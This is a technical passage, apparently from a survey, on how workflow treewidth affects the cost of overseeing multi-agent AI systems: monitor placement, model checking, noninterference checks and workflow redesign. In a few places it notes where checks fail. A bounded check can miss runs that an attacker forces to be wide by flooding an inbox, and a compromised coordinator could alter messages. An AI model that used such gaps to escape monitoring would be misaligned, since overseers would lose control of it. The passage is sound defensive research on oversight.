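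If both are wide, the number of links to remove may still be small. For two-way links, Chu and colleagues find a cut of at most $k$ links in time $k^{O(k)}$ times a polynomial, regardless of the width or the number of forbidden pairs. For one-way links, the problem is W[1]-hard in $k$ even with four forbidden pairs. However, *Tractability of Hard Digraph Cut Problems on Eulerian Instances* (2026) shows that it is fixed-parameter tractable in $k$ plus the number of forbidden pairs if every vertex has as many incoming as outgoing arrows. Any workflow meets this condition if each link has one arrow in each direction and the overseer can remove the two separately.

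The width of the workflow alone is still useful for approximation. *On constant multi-commodity flow-cut gaps for directed minor-free graphs* (2017) gives a polynomial-time method for graphs with one-way links and bounded pathwidth. The method finds a solution whose cost is within a constant factor of the minimum, whichever pairs the policy forbids. The three-hub drawing has pathwidth 3, so this guarantee would hold there even if the policy gave the combined graph a width in the hundreds.

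## Agents with memory and messages: where narrow wiring is not enough

An agent with memory may pass a message on today and hold it back tomorrow. An office might want to know whether its refund agent can ever pay the same claim twice, or whether two agents can get stuck waiting for each other forever. The answers depend on what each agent remembers when a message arrives, which a graph of who talks to whom doesn't show.

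### The wiring and the joint states

The communication graph has a vertex for each agent and an edge between any two agents that can exchange messages. The state graph has a vertex for each joint state, which lists the current state of every agent, and an edge for each possible move from one joint state to another. If messages can wait in a queue, the joint state also includes the queue.

Suppose ten agents work in a line. Each talks only to its neighbours and has ten states, such as idle, drafting or waiting for a reply. The communication graph is a path, so its width is 1, but the state graph can have $10^{10}$ vertices. At a billion joint states a second, a program could visit them all in ten seconds. With twenty agents, it would need about 3,000 years. Ten states per agent is very few, since an agent that remembers ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024.

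The state graph can be wide as well as large. Suppose one agent moves at a time, and each can move up or down by one among its ten states, whatever states the others are in. We can list the 100,000 joint states of the first five agents so that each differs from the next by a single move, and do the same for the other five. Using one list for the rows and the other for the columns gives a 100,000-by-100,000 grid inside the state graph, so the state graph's width is at least 100,000.

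Even a narrow state graph can be too large to explore. The doctoral thesis *Formal Verification* (Ferrara, 2005) describes a binary counter with one component per digit, wired in a line. Each component has three states (0, 1, and 0 with a carry to pass on). Every joint state has exactly one successor, so the width of the state graph is at most 2. With 60 components, the last digit first becomes 1 after about $2^{59}$ steps, or 18 years at a billion steps a second. If that digit triggered a harmful action, any ordinary test would end before the action occurred.

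### Bounding the width of either graph

In model checking, a program tests whether every run of a system satisfies a stated property. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi (2005), in *Treewidth in Verification*, asked which of the two widths makes this easier. Small width in the state graph helps. For example, it gives a polynomial-time method for the μ-calculus, an expressive logic for properties of systems that change over time. No such method was known for state graphs in general. But they see little reason to expect real systems to have narrow state graphs, because two counters running side by side already form a grid.

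The argument that narrow wiring is much more realistic rests on physical limits that often restrict which components can communicate, as when a circuit has to fit on a chip. This argument is weaker for software agents, because a developer can link any two of them and only permissions and habit keep the wiring narrow.

Narrow wiring helps much less when agents have memory and exchange messages. Deciding whether such a system can reach a bad joint state is PSPACE-hard, even if constants bound the size of each component, its number of neighbours, and the pathwidth of the communication graph. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the input size. It includes all of NP, and researchers believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

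This is hard because a line of small agents can serve as a computer's memory. Each agent stores one symbol, and a marker moves back and forth along the line, rewriting the symbols. Determining whether the line can reach a bad state then means determining whether an arbitrary program with that much memory ever reaches a certain point. Checking a simpler property would not help, because model checking concurrent programs is PSPACE-complete even for a fixed formula (Harel, Kupferman and Vardi, 2002).

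Some related checks are harder still. After an update, an office might want to confirm that its agents can do only what the old version could. In the worst case this takes exponential memory, and Ferrara shows that narrow wiring does not change that. Another check is whether a defender has a reply to every move by an attacker, then to every next move, and so on. Pan and Vardi, in *Fixed-Parameter Hierarchies inside PSPACE*, prove that deciding formulas of this kind remains PSPACE-complete even when their width grows only as the logarithm of their size. The problem becomes FPT if both the width and the number of alternating moves are parameters.

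One can also bound the width of each agent's program. *Algorithms for Algebraic Path Properties in Concurrent Systems of Constant Treewidth Components* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2015) does this for questions about data flow and shortest paths, but the number of joint states still multiplies with each added agent.

### Decision diagrams and unrolling

Model checkers often store a set of joint states compactly instead of listing them, commonly as an ordered binary decision diagram. This is a directed graph that tests one yes-or-no variable at each vertex, always in the same order, and ends at 0 or 1. Many paths share vertices, so a small diagram can describe a very large set.

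Ferrara, Pan and Vardi showed that a diagram of polynomial size can represent a formula made of clauses that must all hold, provided the graph linking variables that appear in the same clause has bounded width. *On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (2013) gives the bound as $O(n^k)$ for $n$ variables and width $k$, and proves that for some formulas the exponent must grow roughly as $k/4$. For 100 variables, $n^k$ is a million at width 3 and $10^{20}$ at width 10.

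The rules for a single step of a narrowly wired system may therefore fit in a small diagram. To find the possible next states, the model checker combines this diagram with the set of current states, then removes the variables for the current step, leaving those for the next. It removes each variable by existential quantification, which means making one copy of the diagram with the variable set to true and another with it set to false, then merging them so that the result accepts whatever either copy accepts. Each merge can square the size of the diagram, and a step with 30 variables needs 30 merges. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi show that the guarantee of small diagrams no longer holds once the formulas can include quantification.

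Another approach, unrolling, is to write many steps as one long formula, with a new copy of every variable for each step, and give it to a solver. Ferrara considers a line of $w$ components that each store one bit. Each component's next value depends on its own current value and those of its neighbours. The formula for one step has small width, but unrolling about $h$ steps produces a $w$-by-$h$ grid, so the width is at least the smaller of $w$ and $h$.

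A bag for this grid can hold either the current states of all the agents or the complete histories of a few neighbouring agents. Storing current states takes less space for ten agents over 1,000 steps, but it amounts to listing the joint states. For 1,000 agents over five steps, storing histories takes less space. Three neighbouring agents with six one-bit values each give at most $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rows per bag. Narrow wiring therefore helps with short runs. On long runs, it helps only if something else keeps the joint states or the histories simple.

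### A small core with many simple parts

Joint states are simpler when most of a system's parts are interchangeable. Praveen and Lodaya (2011) study one such case in *Parameterized complexity results for 1-safe Petri nets*. A Petri net has places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add them to others. In a 1-safe net, each place holds at most one token, so it stores one yes-or-no fact, such as whether a particular approval is still unused. In the net's graph, two places share an edge if some transition involves both.

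Deciding whether such a net can reach a given state is W[1]-hard when the parameter is treewidth, or even pathwidth. But model checking is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are the vertex cover number and the length of the property.

Suppose a payment agent has 300 single-use approvals, 100 of each of three kinds. There are $2^{300}$ combinations of used and unused approvals, but what the agent can do next depends only on how many of each kind are left, which gives about a million possibilities. Praveen and Lodaya's method tracks the core (here, the payment agent) exactly, along with one place of each kind and any place named in the property. For the other places, it only limits how often the core can draw on each kind, which turns the check into an integer linear program.

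The length of the property has to be a parameter because a long property can refer to every approval separately. It can therefore encode an arbitrary logical formula about which approvals remain, which makes model checking coNP-hard even when the vertex cover number is 2.

The three-hub drawing of Anthropic's 1,000-agent run has a vertex cover number of 3, but this doesn't mean the result applies, because the vertices of a Petri net represent facts about the agents rather than the agents themselves. If each of the 999 helpers can switch between "idle" and "working", each has its own pair of linked places. Any vertex cover must include at least one place from each pair, so the net's vertex cover number is at least 999. The result therefore suits parts with almost no memory, such as approvals or tickets, better than it suits agents.

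A small vertex cover also helps when places can hold any number of tokens. *Small Vertex Cover makes Petri Net Coverability and Boundedness Easier* (2010) shows that a small cover reduces the memory needed to decide whether tokens can accumulate without limit, if the number of tokens that move at once is also a parameter.

### States that only move one way

An agent has fewer possible histories if it can never return to an earlier state. In *On the impact of treewidth in the computational complexity of freezing dynamics*, Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2020) call a network "freezing" if its states are ordered and no vertex ever moves to an earlier one. In an epidemic, for example, people might go from healthy to infected to recovered. With two states, an agent can change at most once, so it has 101 possible histories over 100 moments instead of $2^{100}$. With three states in a fixed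 order, it has 5,151.

The method stores these histories in the bags of a tree decomposition. Each row gives a history for every vertex in the bag and all its neighbours, so that the method can check that every change followed the rules. It runs in polynomial time if the number of states, the number of neighbours per vertex and the width are all bounded. It can also handle questions without a time limit, because the network can reach any reachable configuration in a polynomial number of steps.

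Polynomial time may still be too long. On a line of agents, a bag of two agents has two further neighbours, so if each agent has two states, the bag needs up to $101^4$ rows, about 100 million, over 100 moments. With three states per agent, it needs up to about $7 \times 10^{14}$ rows.

The problem is W[2]-hard when width is the only parameter, even with a fixed number of states and neighbours, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Without a limit on neighbours, even a star, which has width 1, can encode an NP-hard problem, because its hub can test whether its neighbours' values satisfy an arbitrary logical formula. Such a limit excludes most workflows in which a lead agent reads every other agent's output.

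Goles and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Deciding whether one joint state can lead to another is NP-complete on suitable families of graphs whose width grows as a power of the number of vertices, even for a single fixed rule under which a vertex responds only to which states appear among its neighbours. Width therefore separates easy families from hard ones among one-way systems with few neighbours per agent, at least in the worst case. If states can move back, the same question is PSPACE-complete even on a ring, which has width 2.

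### Labels that rise and labels that fall

Security labels can satisfy the one-way condition. In a system like FIDES, which tracks labels on data, combining data can only make the label stricter. With three possible readers and one mark of trust, an agent that carries the combined label of everything it has read can change its label at most four times, because each change removes a reader or the mark.

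If agents only pass their labels along, the overseer does not need the freezing result, because a reachability search finds the final labels in linear time. The result becomes useful when a label restricts what an agent may do next. Suppose an agent may no longer write to a shared store after reading untrusted mail. It can then copy a customer record to the store before it reads the mail, but not after. The overseer can use the tables of histories to check whether any order of events leads to a leak. Any other memory that affects what the agent does must also change in only one direction.

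Declassification deliberately lowers a label, for instance when a person approves a redacted file for release. An agent could then alternate between "secret" and "public" any number of times. This brings back $2^{100}$ possible histories, and the theorem no longer applies.

Limiting the number of declassifications restores the one-way condition. If each agent may have its label lowered at most three times, we can add a counter to its state and order the states by the counter first. The two labels and four counter values give eight states, and every declassification counts as a move up. The office can also keep the old agent's label unchanged and give the released file to a new agent, which adds a vertex during the run. Starting a new agent for each customer likewise preserves the one-way condition, while clearing an old agent's memory breaks it.

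### Checking only the narrow runs

One can measure each run instead of the system. In the graph of a run, the vertices are events. Edges join each event to the same agent's next event, the sending of each message to its receipt, and the start of each delegated task to its return.

*Bounded treewidth, multiple context-free grammars, and downward closures* (Aiswarya, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) studies automata with several stacks, which can model recursive programs that run in parallel and share memory. An agent needs a stack if it can delegate subtasks nested to any depth, waiting for each result and then resuming where it left off. Whether a system with several stacks can reach a bad state is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. Aiswarya and colleagues explain that many decidable versions of the problem amount to considering only runs whose graphs have width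 at most some constant $k$.

The restriction works because a run graph of width at most $k$ can be written as a tree whose labels come from a finite set. A finite automaton that reads trees can check that the tree describes a genuine run and that the run contains the fault. A program can always decide whether such an automaton accepts at least one tree.

Messages can make a check undecidable even without stacks. Fortin and Gastin (2016), in *Verification of Parameterized Communicating Automata via Split-width*, explain that two processes are enough if their message queues have no size limit. The communication graph of two processes is a single edge, so bounding its width cannot make the check decidable. With an unlimited number of processes, the problem is undecidable even if the queues are limited.

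If two agents take turns, each replying to a message before the other sends the next, the run has width 2 however long it lasts. Suppose instead that one agent sends 50 drafts before the other reads any, the other corrects and returns all 50 before the first reads any, and they continue for 20 passes. Each pass is a row of 50 events, and each draft links its events in successive rows. The run therefore contains a 50-by-20 grid and has width at least 20.

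A check limited to width 10 would not cover this run. Any fault the check finds is a real fault in the model, but the check would miss one that appears only on the twentieth pass. An attacker who can flood the inbox might be able to cause such runs deliberately.

The check misses nothing if the platform enforces a rule that keeps every run narrow, such as requiring each agent to wait for a reply before sending another message. *Scope-bounded multistack pushdown systems* proves that limiting scope keeps every run narrow in systems with several stacks. Limiting scope means, roughly, that each delegated task has to return within a limited number of turns.

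The run graphs stay narrow partly because they keep an agent's memory in a fixed set of states. FORGE's event graphs have no such limit and grow wider with every model output.

### Comparing pairs of runs

Some leaks are invisible in any single run. For example, FIDES allows an agent's choice of tool to depend on a secret record, a leak that shows up only when one compares runs with different records. A condition that relates several runs is called a hyperproperty. Finkbeiner, Seidl and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops*, check a hyperproperty called noninterference, which requires that if two runs differ only in information an agent should not have, the agent observes the same things in both.

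The main example is a system for reviewing conference papers. Committee members declare conflicts of interest, receive papers and write reviews. They then repeatedly read the other reviews of those papers and revise their own. Members should learn nothing about the reviews of a paper if they have declared a conflict with it. The check has to cover any number of members, papers and rounds of discussion.

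Declassification causes less trouble in this approach because the policy specifies which reviews each member may see. The check compares only pairs of runs in which those reviews are the same.

Whether the conference system leaks depends on how the other participants behave. A "stubborn" agent never lets what it learns affect its choices, while a "causal" agent may. The system is safe if everyone is stubborn, but one causal reviewer is enough for a leak. That reviewer can paste a review of one paper into the review form for another, where a colleague with a conflict of interest on the first paper can read it.

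Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that noninterference is decidable for any number of stubborn agents and a fixed number of causal ones. The main condition is that whenever a step updates a record, the entry must name every agent and item that the step involved. If a violation exists, there is then also one with only a few participants. For the conference with one causal agent, it is enough to consider four reviewers, two papers and two reviews. Their program, NIWO, gave these results:

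| Workflow | Causal agents | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notebook with private entries | 1 | safe | 2.9 s |
| Conference reviews | 0 | safe | 2.5 s |
| Conference reviews | 1 | leak | 92 s |
| University grades | 0 | safe | 0.01 s |
| University grades | 2 | leak | 1.3 s |

If the number of causal agents is unlimited, the problem is undecidable. Earlier work had solved it for workflows without loops, even when every agent is causal, so it is the loop that makes the problem undecidable.

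A language model's output can depend on anything in its input, so an AI agent is causal unless something keeps the secret from it. An overseer could use this method to look for leaks that need one or two causal agents, but passing that check would not rule out a leak that needs three. The formula also grows exponentially with the number of participants, and each additional causal agent requires several more participants. The result depends on limiting what steps may write and how many agents may act on secrets, and width plays no part in it.

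### Model checking of agent plans in 2026

The realistic workflows that NIWO checked have at most five steps, not counting repetitions. Work on language-model agents has not solved the problem of scale either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that model checking is the most common algorithmic basis for verifying agents' plans, but none of the approaches in the 38 studies it covers is sound, complete, scalable, true to the intended meaning and able to keep the agents useful all at once. Monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short runs.

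Writing a correct model of the workflow may be a greater obstacle than the number of states. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning. The survey rates most of its main findings at its lowest level of certainty, so figures like this could change considerably. Still, a model checker given the wrong rules for a workflow will explore the wrong state graph, even if that graph is narrow.

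## Redesigning a workflow to lower its width

When a workflow is too wide for a check, the overseer can change the workflow instead of looking for a better algorithm. Some changes lower the width by removing routes that data could take. Others only make the drawing narrower, without restricting what the agents can do.

### What each change does to the width

Most of these effects follow from the earlier observation that adding one vertex to every bag raises the width by at most one. Removing an agent lowers the width by at most one, because one can put the agent back into every bag. Removing a link also lowers the width by at most one, because adding one of its ends to every bag covers the link.

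| Change | Effect on the width | Do the real flows change? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent, tool or store | falls by at most 1 | yes |
| Remove a link | falls by at most 1 | only if the permission goes too |
| Merge a connected group into one vertex | never rises | no, unless one agent takes over the group's work |
| Split a vertex into two copies | rises or falls by at most 1 | only if the copies share no memory |
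| Put a new checkpoint in the middle of a link | none | yes, the checkpoint can block or alter data |
| Add a hub | rises by at most 1 | yes, unless the hub was there but missing from the drawing |
| Replace all links among $m$ agents with one hub | falls from $m-1$ to 1 | depends on what the hub forwards |

Which links are removed matters more than how many. In the expanded office, which has width 3, revoking any one of the three added permissions lowers the width to 2, but removing the link between the lead agent and the search agent leaves it at 3.

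The last row of the table can describe two different situations. If the agents always communicated through a shared database and someone had drawn this as direct links, adding the database to the drawing doesn't change the workflow. If the agents used to message each other directly and now have to go through a relay, the workflow itself has changed, and a log at the relay captures every message. But the relay prevents leaks only if it blocks some messages. If it forwards everything, each agent can still influence every other, and a reachability search gives the same result as before.

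### A thousand agents in a hundred teams

Suppose 1,000 agents can all message each other directly, so the workflow's width is 999. The overseer divides them into 100 teams of ten. Teammates can still all message each other, but only the team's lead can contact anyone outside the team, and the leads report to a new coordinator.

We can make one bag for each team and one for each lead paired with the coordinator. The width is exactly 9, because the largest bags have ten members and each team is a clique of ten. For monitor placement, each team's table has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rows, and all the tables together have about 103,000.

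However, monitor placement was already trivial on the original graph, where any 999 agents will do. The redesign helps more with checks whose rules vary from link to link, such as giving every agent a configuration compatible with those of its contacts. With three possible configurations, each team needs at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rows. With 20 configurations, checking all 100 teams would take about 12 days at a billion rows a second. Teams of five would need only 3.2 million rows each, and checking them all would take less than a second. The running time depends far more on the size of the teams than on their number.

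The drawback is that 495,000 of the 499,500 pairs of agents lose their direct link. A message between ordinary members of different teams now passes through two leads and the coordinator. If each of these three passes on a given detail 90% of the time, the detail arrives 73% of the time.

The new design also has 101 points of failure that the old one lacked. Losing the coordinator separates all the teams, and losing a lead cuts nine agents off from the rest. A compromised coordinator could alter every message between teams. If each team has a lead and a deputy who both report to two coordinators, no single failure disconnects any other agent, and the width stays at 9 because the new bags hold only four vertices each.

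The overseer can also restore some direct links between teams without raising the width. Each team is a clique, so the width of the whole graph is either 9 (the width of one team) or the width of the graph formed by the agents with outside contacts and all links among them, including those within a team, whichever is larger. For example, one specialist per team could join a shared forum, but linking all 100 specialists directly would raise the width to 99.

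### Removing as few links as possible

An overseer might prefer to keep as many links as a width of 9 allows. By the edge-counting bound, a graph of 1,000 agents can keep at most $9 \times 991 + 36 = 8{,}955$ links, with nine for each of 991 agents and 36 among the last nine. A workflow reaches this limit, for example, if nine agents can message everyone and there are no other links.

| Wiring | Links | Width | Fewest agents to monitor | Longest route between two agents |
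|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 499,500 | 999 | 999 | 1 link |
| 100 fully linked teams and a coordinator | 4,600 | 9 | 900 | 4 links |
| 100 teams linked only through their leads | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 4 links |
| Nine hub agents | 8,955 | 9 | 9 | 2 links |

The second and fourth designs have the same width, but one needs 900 monitors and the other nine. The nine-hub design also has shorter routes, but each hub agent may receive messages from 999 others, more than a language model could read carefully. Width does not measure the number of monitors, the length of routes, or the message load on each agent, so it is a poor sole objective for a redesign.

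On an arbitrary graph, finding the fewest removals that reach a target width is usually hard. If the target is part of the input, even asking whether zero removals are enough is the NP-complete problem of computing the width. For a fixed target, the difficulty depends on what the overseer may remove:

- **Agents.** Reaching width 0 means leaving no links, which is the vertex cover problem from the logging check. Reaching width 1 means leaving no cycles. Both are NP-hard, and so is every higher target.
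- **Links.** Width 1 is easy. The overseer keeps a set of links that connects everything without forming a cycle, and can quickly find the most valuable such set by considering links in order of value. Every higher target is NP-hard.

Both versions are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when the parameter is the target width $w$ plus the number of removals $d$. Each removal lowers the width by at most one, so a graph wider than $w+d$ has no solution. The remaining graphs have width at most $w+d$, and monadic second-order logic can express that the width is at most $w$ after the removals, so Courcelle's theorem applies. This is useful when a workflow is nearly narrow enough. For example, in the three-hub drawing of Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, reaching width 1 takes at least two removals, and removing any two of the hubs is enough.

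### Workflows without jumps

Building a workflow that never becomes wide may be easier than redesigning a wide one. Programmers have long argued against code that uses "goto" to jump anywhere and for structured code, in which every branch and loop is a block with one entry and one exit. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that structured code also has small width.

Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle explain in *The Treewidth of Java Programs* why each kind of jump adds at most one to the width of a control-flow graph, however often the program uses it. Nested blocks alone give a width of at most 2. If the language also lets code leave a loop early, all such exits from one loop lead to the same place, so we can add that place to the bags of the tree decomposition that cover the loop's own code. A loop nested inside has its own exit point, which replaces the outer one in its bags.

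| Language, without goto | Constructs that add to the width | Thorup's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Algol, Pascal | conditions that stop once the answer is known | 3 |
| Modula-2 | the same, plus early exits from loops and early returns | 5 |
| C | the same, plus skipping to a loop's next round | 6 |

The bound for C was slightly too low. *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found a width of 7 in some variants of C, and uses 7 as the general limit for structured programs.

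An agent workflow can follow the same rules. It might leave a loop when the budget runs out, skip to the next customer, or end the run early. With nested blocks and these three kinds of jump, the control-flow graph has width at most 5, however many steps it has. If every step also reads and writes five shared channels, adding them to every bag gives a width of at most 10.

The guarantee fails when a program can jump to any enclosing level. Java has no goto, but programmers can label a loop and jump out of several nested loops at once. Gustedt and colleagues construct programs with $k$ labels whose width is at least $2k+1$. A workflow could become wide in the same way if a deeply nested agent can return its task to any of ten levels above it.

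Real programs stay well below these limits. Gustedt and colleagues measured 9,387 methods from Java's standard library and found an average width of at most 2.7. Nearly all had width 2 or 3, and only one reached 5. People who write agent workflows may have different habits, especially in frameworks that let a step choose any other step as its successor.

Width also understates how simple structured programs are. A set of separate cliques of six has width 5, but no structured program has such a graph. Cai and colleagues therefore built a decomposition from the three ways of combining program blocks (one after another, as alternatives, or in a loop). They used it to assign a program's variables to a processor's registers, the few places that hold the values it is working on. Their exact method handled up to 20 registers, compared with eight for earlier exact methods. If a workflow is written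 in nested blocks, an overseer could likewise read the decomposition directly from the code instead of searching for one.

### Converting an existing process

Ramshaw (1988) lists the conditions under which a programmer can replace gotos with other constructs. One loop containing if-statements is always enough if the new program only has to produce the same results. In an office, the equivalent would be a router that reads a "next step" field, calls that step and waits for it to finish. The graph becomes a star of width 1, but the field now holds the rules about order. A search that deletes the human reviewer from the graph would still find a route from the router to every tool, so it would raise false alarms everywhere. Tracking the field's value would remove the false alarms but bring back the original graph and its width.

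Business processes are harder to convert than ordinary programs because some of their steps run at the same time. Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2011), in *Maximal Structuring of Acyclic Process Models*, study processes without loops. They require the new version to preserve which steps can run in parallel, as well as their order. Their method works as follows:

1. For each pair of steps, record whether one comes before the other, whether they exclude each other, or whether they can run in parallel.
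2. Find groups of steps that all have the same relation to each step outside the group, and arrange these groups into a hierarchy.
3. Turn each group into a sequence, a choice or a parallel block. If a group contains only choices and sequences but has no simpler subgroups, rewrite it with techniques from compilers.

The conversion fails if a group has no simpler subgroups and contains steps that can run in parallel. The method then structures everything around and inside that group but leaves the group itself unchanged.

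This can happen with only four steps. Suppose an office starts a search and a records lookup at the same time. The bug report depends only on the search, while the reply depends on both. No arrangement of nested blocks reproduces exactly these dependencies. If the search takes two minutes, the lookup four, the bug report five and the reply three, the original process finishes in seven minutes. The best nested version takes nine because it makes some step wait unnecessarily.

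This process does not need to be converted to lower its width. Its graph has width 2 even with a start and a finish added, which is no more than nested blocks can have. A structured process always has a small width, but many unstructured processes do too.

Some other processes can be converted only by duplicating steps. Suppose a complaint leads to either an apology or a refund, and a return leads to either a refund or an exchange. The refund step belongs to both branches, so the branches are not separate blocks. Including the start and finish, the graph has seven vertices and width 3. Giving each branch its own refund step lowers the width to 2 and adds one vertex.

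Each copy is another step to maintain, and any change to the refund policy now has to be made in both. The copies are truly separate only if the agents that perform them share no memory.

### Editing the graph to steer an agent

Finding the best redesign to change an agent's behavior can be hard even on a narrow graph. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that procrastinates as it moves through an acyclic graph of tasks, where each link has a cost. At every vertex, the agent counts the next link at full cost but multiplies all later costs, and the final reward, by a factor $\beta$ of at most 1. It takes the first link of the route with the lowest perceived cost, then reconsiders. It gives up if that perceived cost exceeds the discounted reward.

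In one example, an engineer has to deploy an AI system, and a manager wants a full evaluation first. The factor is ½, so the reward of 36 feels like 18.

| Route | Costs in order | How costly it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 10 + 20/2 = 20 |
| Partial testing | 10, 8, 8 | 10 + 16/2 = 18 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 10 + 12/2 = 16 |

The engineer takes the shortcut. If the manager only removes it, the engineer chooses partial testing instead, so the manager also adds a link of cost 1 from the first stop on the partial-testing route to the start of the evaluation. The engineer still sets out to do partial testing, but at that stop the evaluation appears to cost less (1 + 20/2 = 11) than continuing (8 + 8/2 = 12), so these two edits are enough to get the evaluation done.

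The general problem is to find the fewest links to add or remove so that the agent reaches the goal through every required link. Belova and colleagues solve it in time

$$|L|^{O(t)} \cdot m^{O(1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of links and $t$ is the width of the graph that includes every link the manager is allowed to add. $L$ is the set of different total costs that a route from any vertex to the goal can have. The tables have to record how far each vertex in a bag is from the goal, which is why the number of possible distances matters. If costs are whole numbers up to 5 and no route has more than ten links, there are at most 51 distances, so four vertices have about 6.8 million combinations.

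The problem is FPT in $t$ and $|L|$ together, but small width alone does not make it tractable. It is trivial at width 1, where there is only one route, but already NP-hard at width 2. Belova and colleagues prove this using a puzzle in which one must pick a number from each of several lists to reach an exact total. They turn each list into a set of parallel links weighted by the numbers in that list. The agent takes the required link only if the remaining route with the lowest total weight through these sets has exactly the right weight.

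The same construction shows that the problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of vertices, if parallel links are allowed. Without parallel links, it is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the vertex cover number plus the length of the longest route. Restricting costs to a few values, such as "low", "medium" and "high", helps much more, because the running time is polynomial when the number of cost values and the width are both fixed.

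These are theorems about a model from behavioural economics. Belova and colleagues suggest that the model could apply to autonomous agents, but they don't test whether language models discount future effort this way.

### What sparser communication costs

The value of a redesign also depends on how well the agents work afterwards. Several 2026 experiments compare ways of connecting the same kind of agents, but none measures treewidth.

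Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, ran the same ten agents as one group and as separate teams. Which arrangement scored higher depended on the task, and the difference was as large as 13 percentage points. They also gave 23 hard mathematics problems to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%, a difference of only five problems. A system that explored several lines of reasoning and had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. Agents that collaborate throughout tend to settle on the same idea too early, so removing some links between them may improve their work.

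A narrow graph can still support a lot of collaboration. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that looked for software vulnerabilities, reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum and sent them to an arbiter. If the forum and the arbiter are hubs and there are no other links, the graph has width 2. The group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's vulnerabilities were in parts of the code where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the parts assigned to both, the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so using both would have been better than using either alone.

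In another Anthropic experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Telling them to take assignments from a "CEO" agent made little difference. This is weak evidence about hierarchies, because all the games were bad and the agents still shared a forum and a code repository. The instruction removed no links, so the width of the permitted graph stayed the same.

Dividing information among agents can lead to worse decisions even when they can all talk to each other. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire, and gave each agent some of the facts needed. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5, the best model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In the 100-team design,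 the leads and the coordinator would also have to relay the facts that only some agents knew.

A central agent seems to help in some settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who each had their own agent and had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the results were worse than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a team leader and stating clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Agents placing group orders did better when they had to read their messages before ordering, which requires no change to the graph. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that centralised and decentralised teams are vulnerable in different ways, as the theory of computer networks predicts.

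The most direct evidence about missing links comes from the October 2026 study by Gong and colleagues, whose system adds a link after a run and keeps the new answer only if it looks better. Of the 28,560 possible links they tried, 613 (2.1%) delivered a fact that the receiver lacked and then used. In about half of these cases, the workflow had no route between the two agents. In the rest, agents along the route had rewritten the message until the fact was gone. Long routes through leads and coordinators can lose facts in the same way.

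Adding every possible link was a poor solution. The table shows results on a web tool-use benchmark that gives partial credit for each tool call.

| Wiring | Average score | Requests fully served | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 0.635 | 39.6% | 1.00× |
| All possible links added | 0.651 | 34.4% | 1.75× |
| One chosen link, on half of the requests | 0.686 | 44.8% | 1.44× |

With all the links in place, some agents replaced correct answers with other agents' mistakes. The content of the message in the single link also mattered. The same agents scored 0.667 when rerun without a message, and filler text of the same length added only 0.003.

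Gong and colleagues also tested workflows from AgentPrune, an earlier system that removes apparently redundant links. Adding a chosen link raised the workflows' score on web tool use from 0.418 to 0.471, and on questions that combine several facts from 0.562 to 0.608. The pruned workflows therefore lacked useful links, but Gong and colleagues don't report whether AgentPrune had removed them, so pruning may not be the cause. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, but the method also raised scores by 3 to 5 points on four newer models.

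If most missing links do no harm and a few matter a great deal, an overseer can start with a narrow workflow and add a link only when a run shows that an agent lacked a fact it needed. Each new link must still pass the information-flow checks, because the policy may forbid the agent to see that fact.

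## Testing whether width predicts the cost of oversight

The theorems about width cover only the worst case. Showing that width predicts how long it takes to check the workflows people actually build would require running the same checks on real workflows of similar size but different widths, and finding that the wider ones take longer. The difference should appear only in checks whose methods depend on width, such as monitor placement. If a plain reachability search also took longer on wider workflows, width would probably be a proxy for something simpler, such as the number of links.

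No published study appears to have tested whether width predicts the cost of oversight, or even to have measured the treewidth of a collection of agent workflows. The available evidence comes from the published sizes of a few workflows and from other fields.

### Workflows too small to test the prediction

The 18 benchmark workflows by Xavier and colleagues average 8.2 vertices and 8.2 edges. Their largest case study, a compliance-review pipeline built with Google ADK, has 13 vertices and 16 edges. These counts limit the widths because they determine how many independent cycles a connected graph has, which is the number of edges one must remove to leave a tree. If the pipeline is connected, it has $16 - 13 + 1 = 4$ independent cycles.

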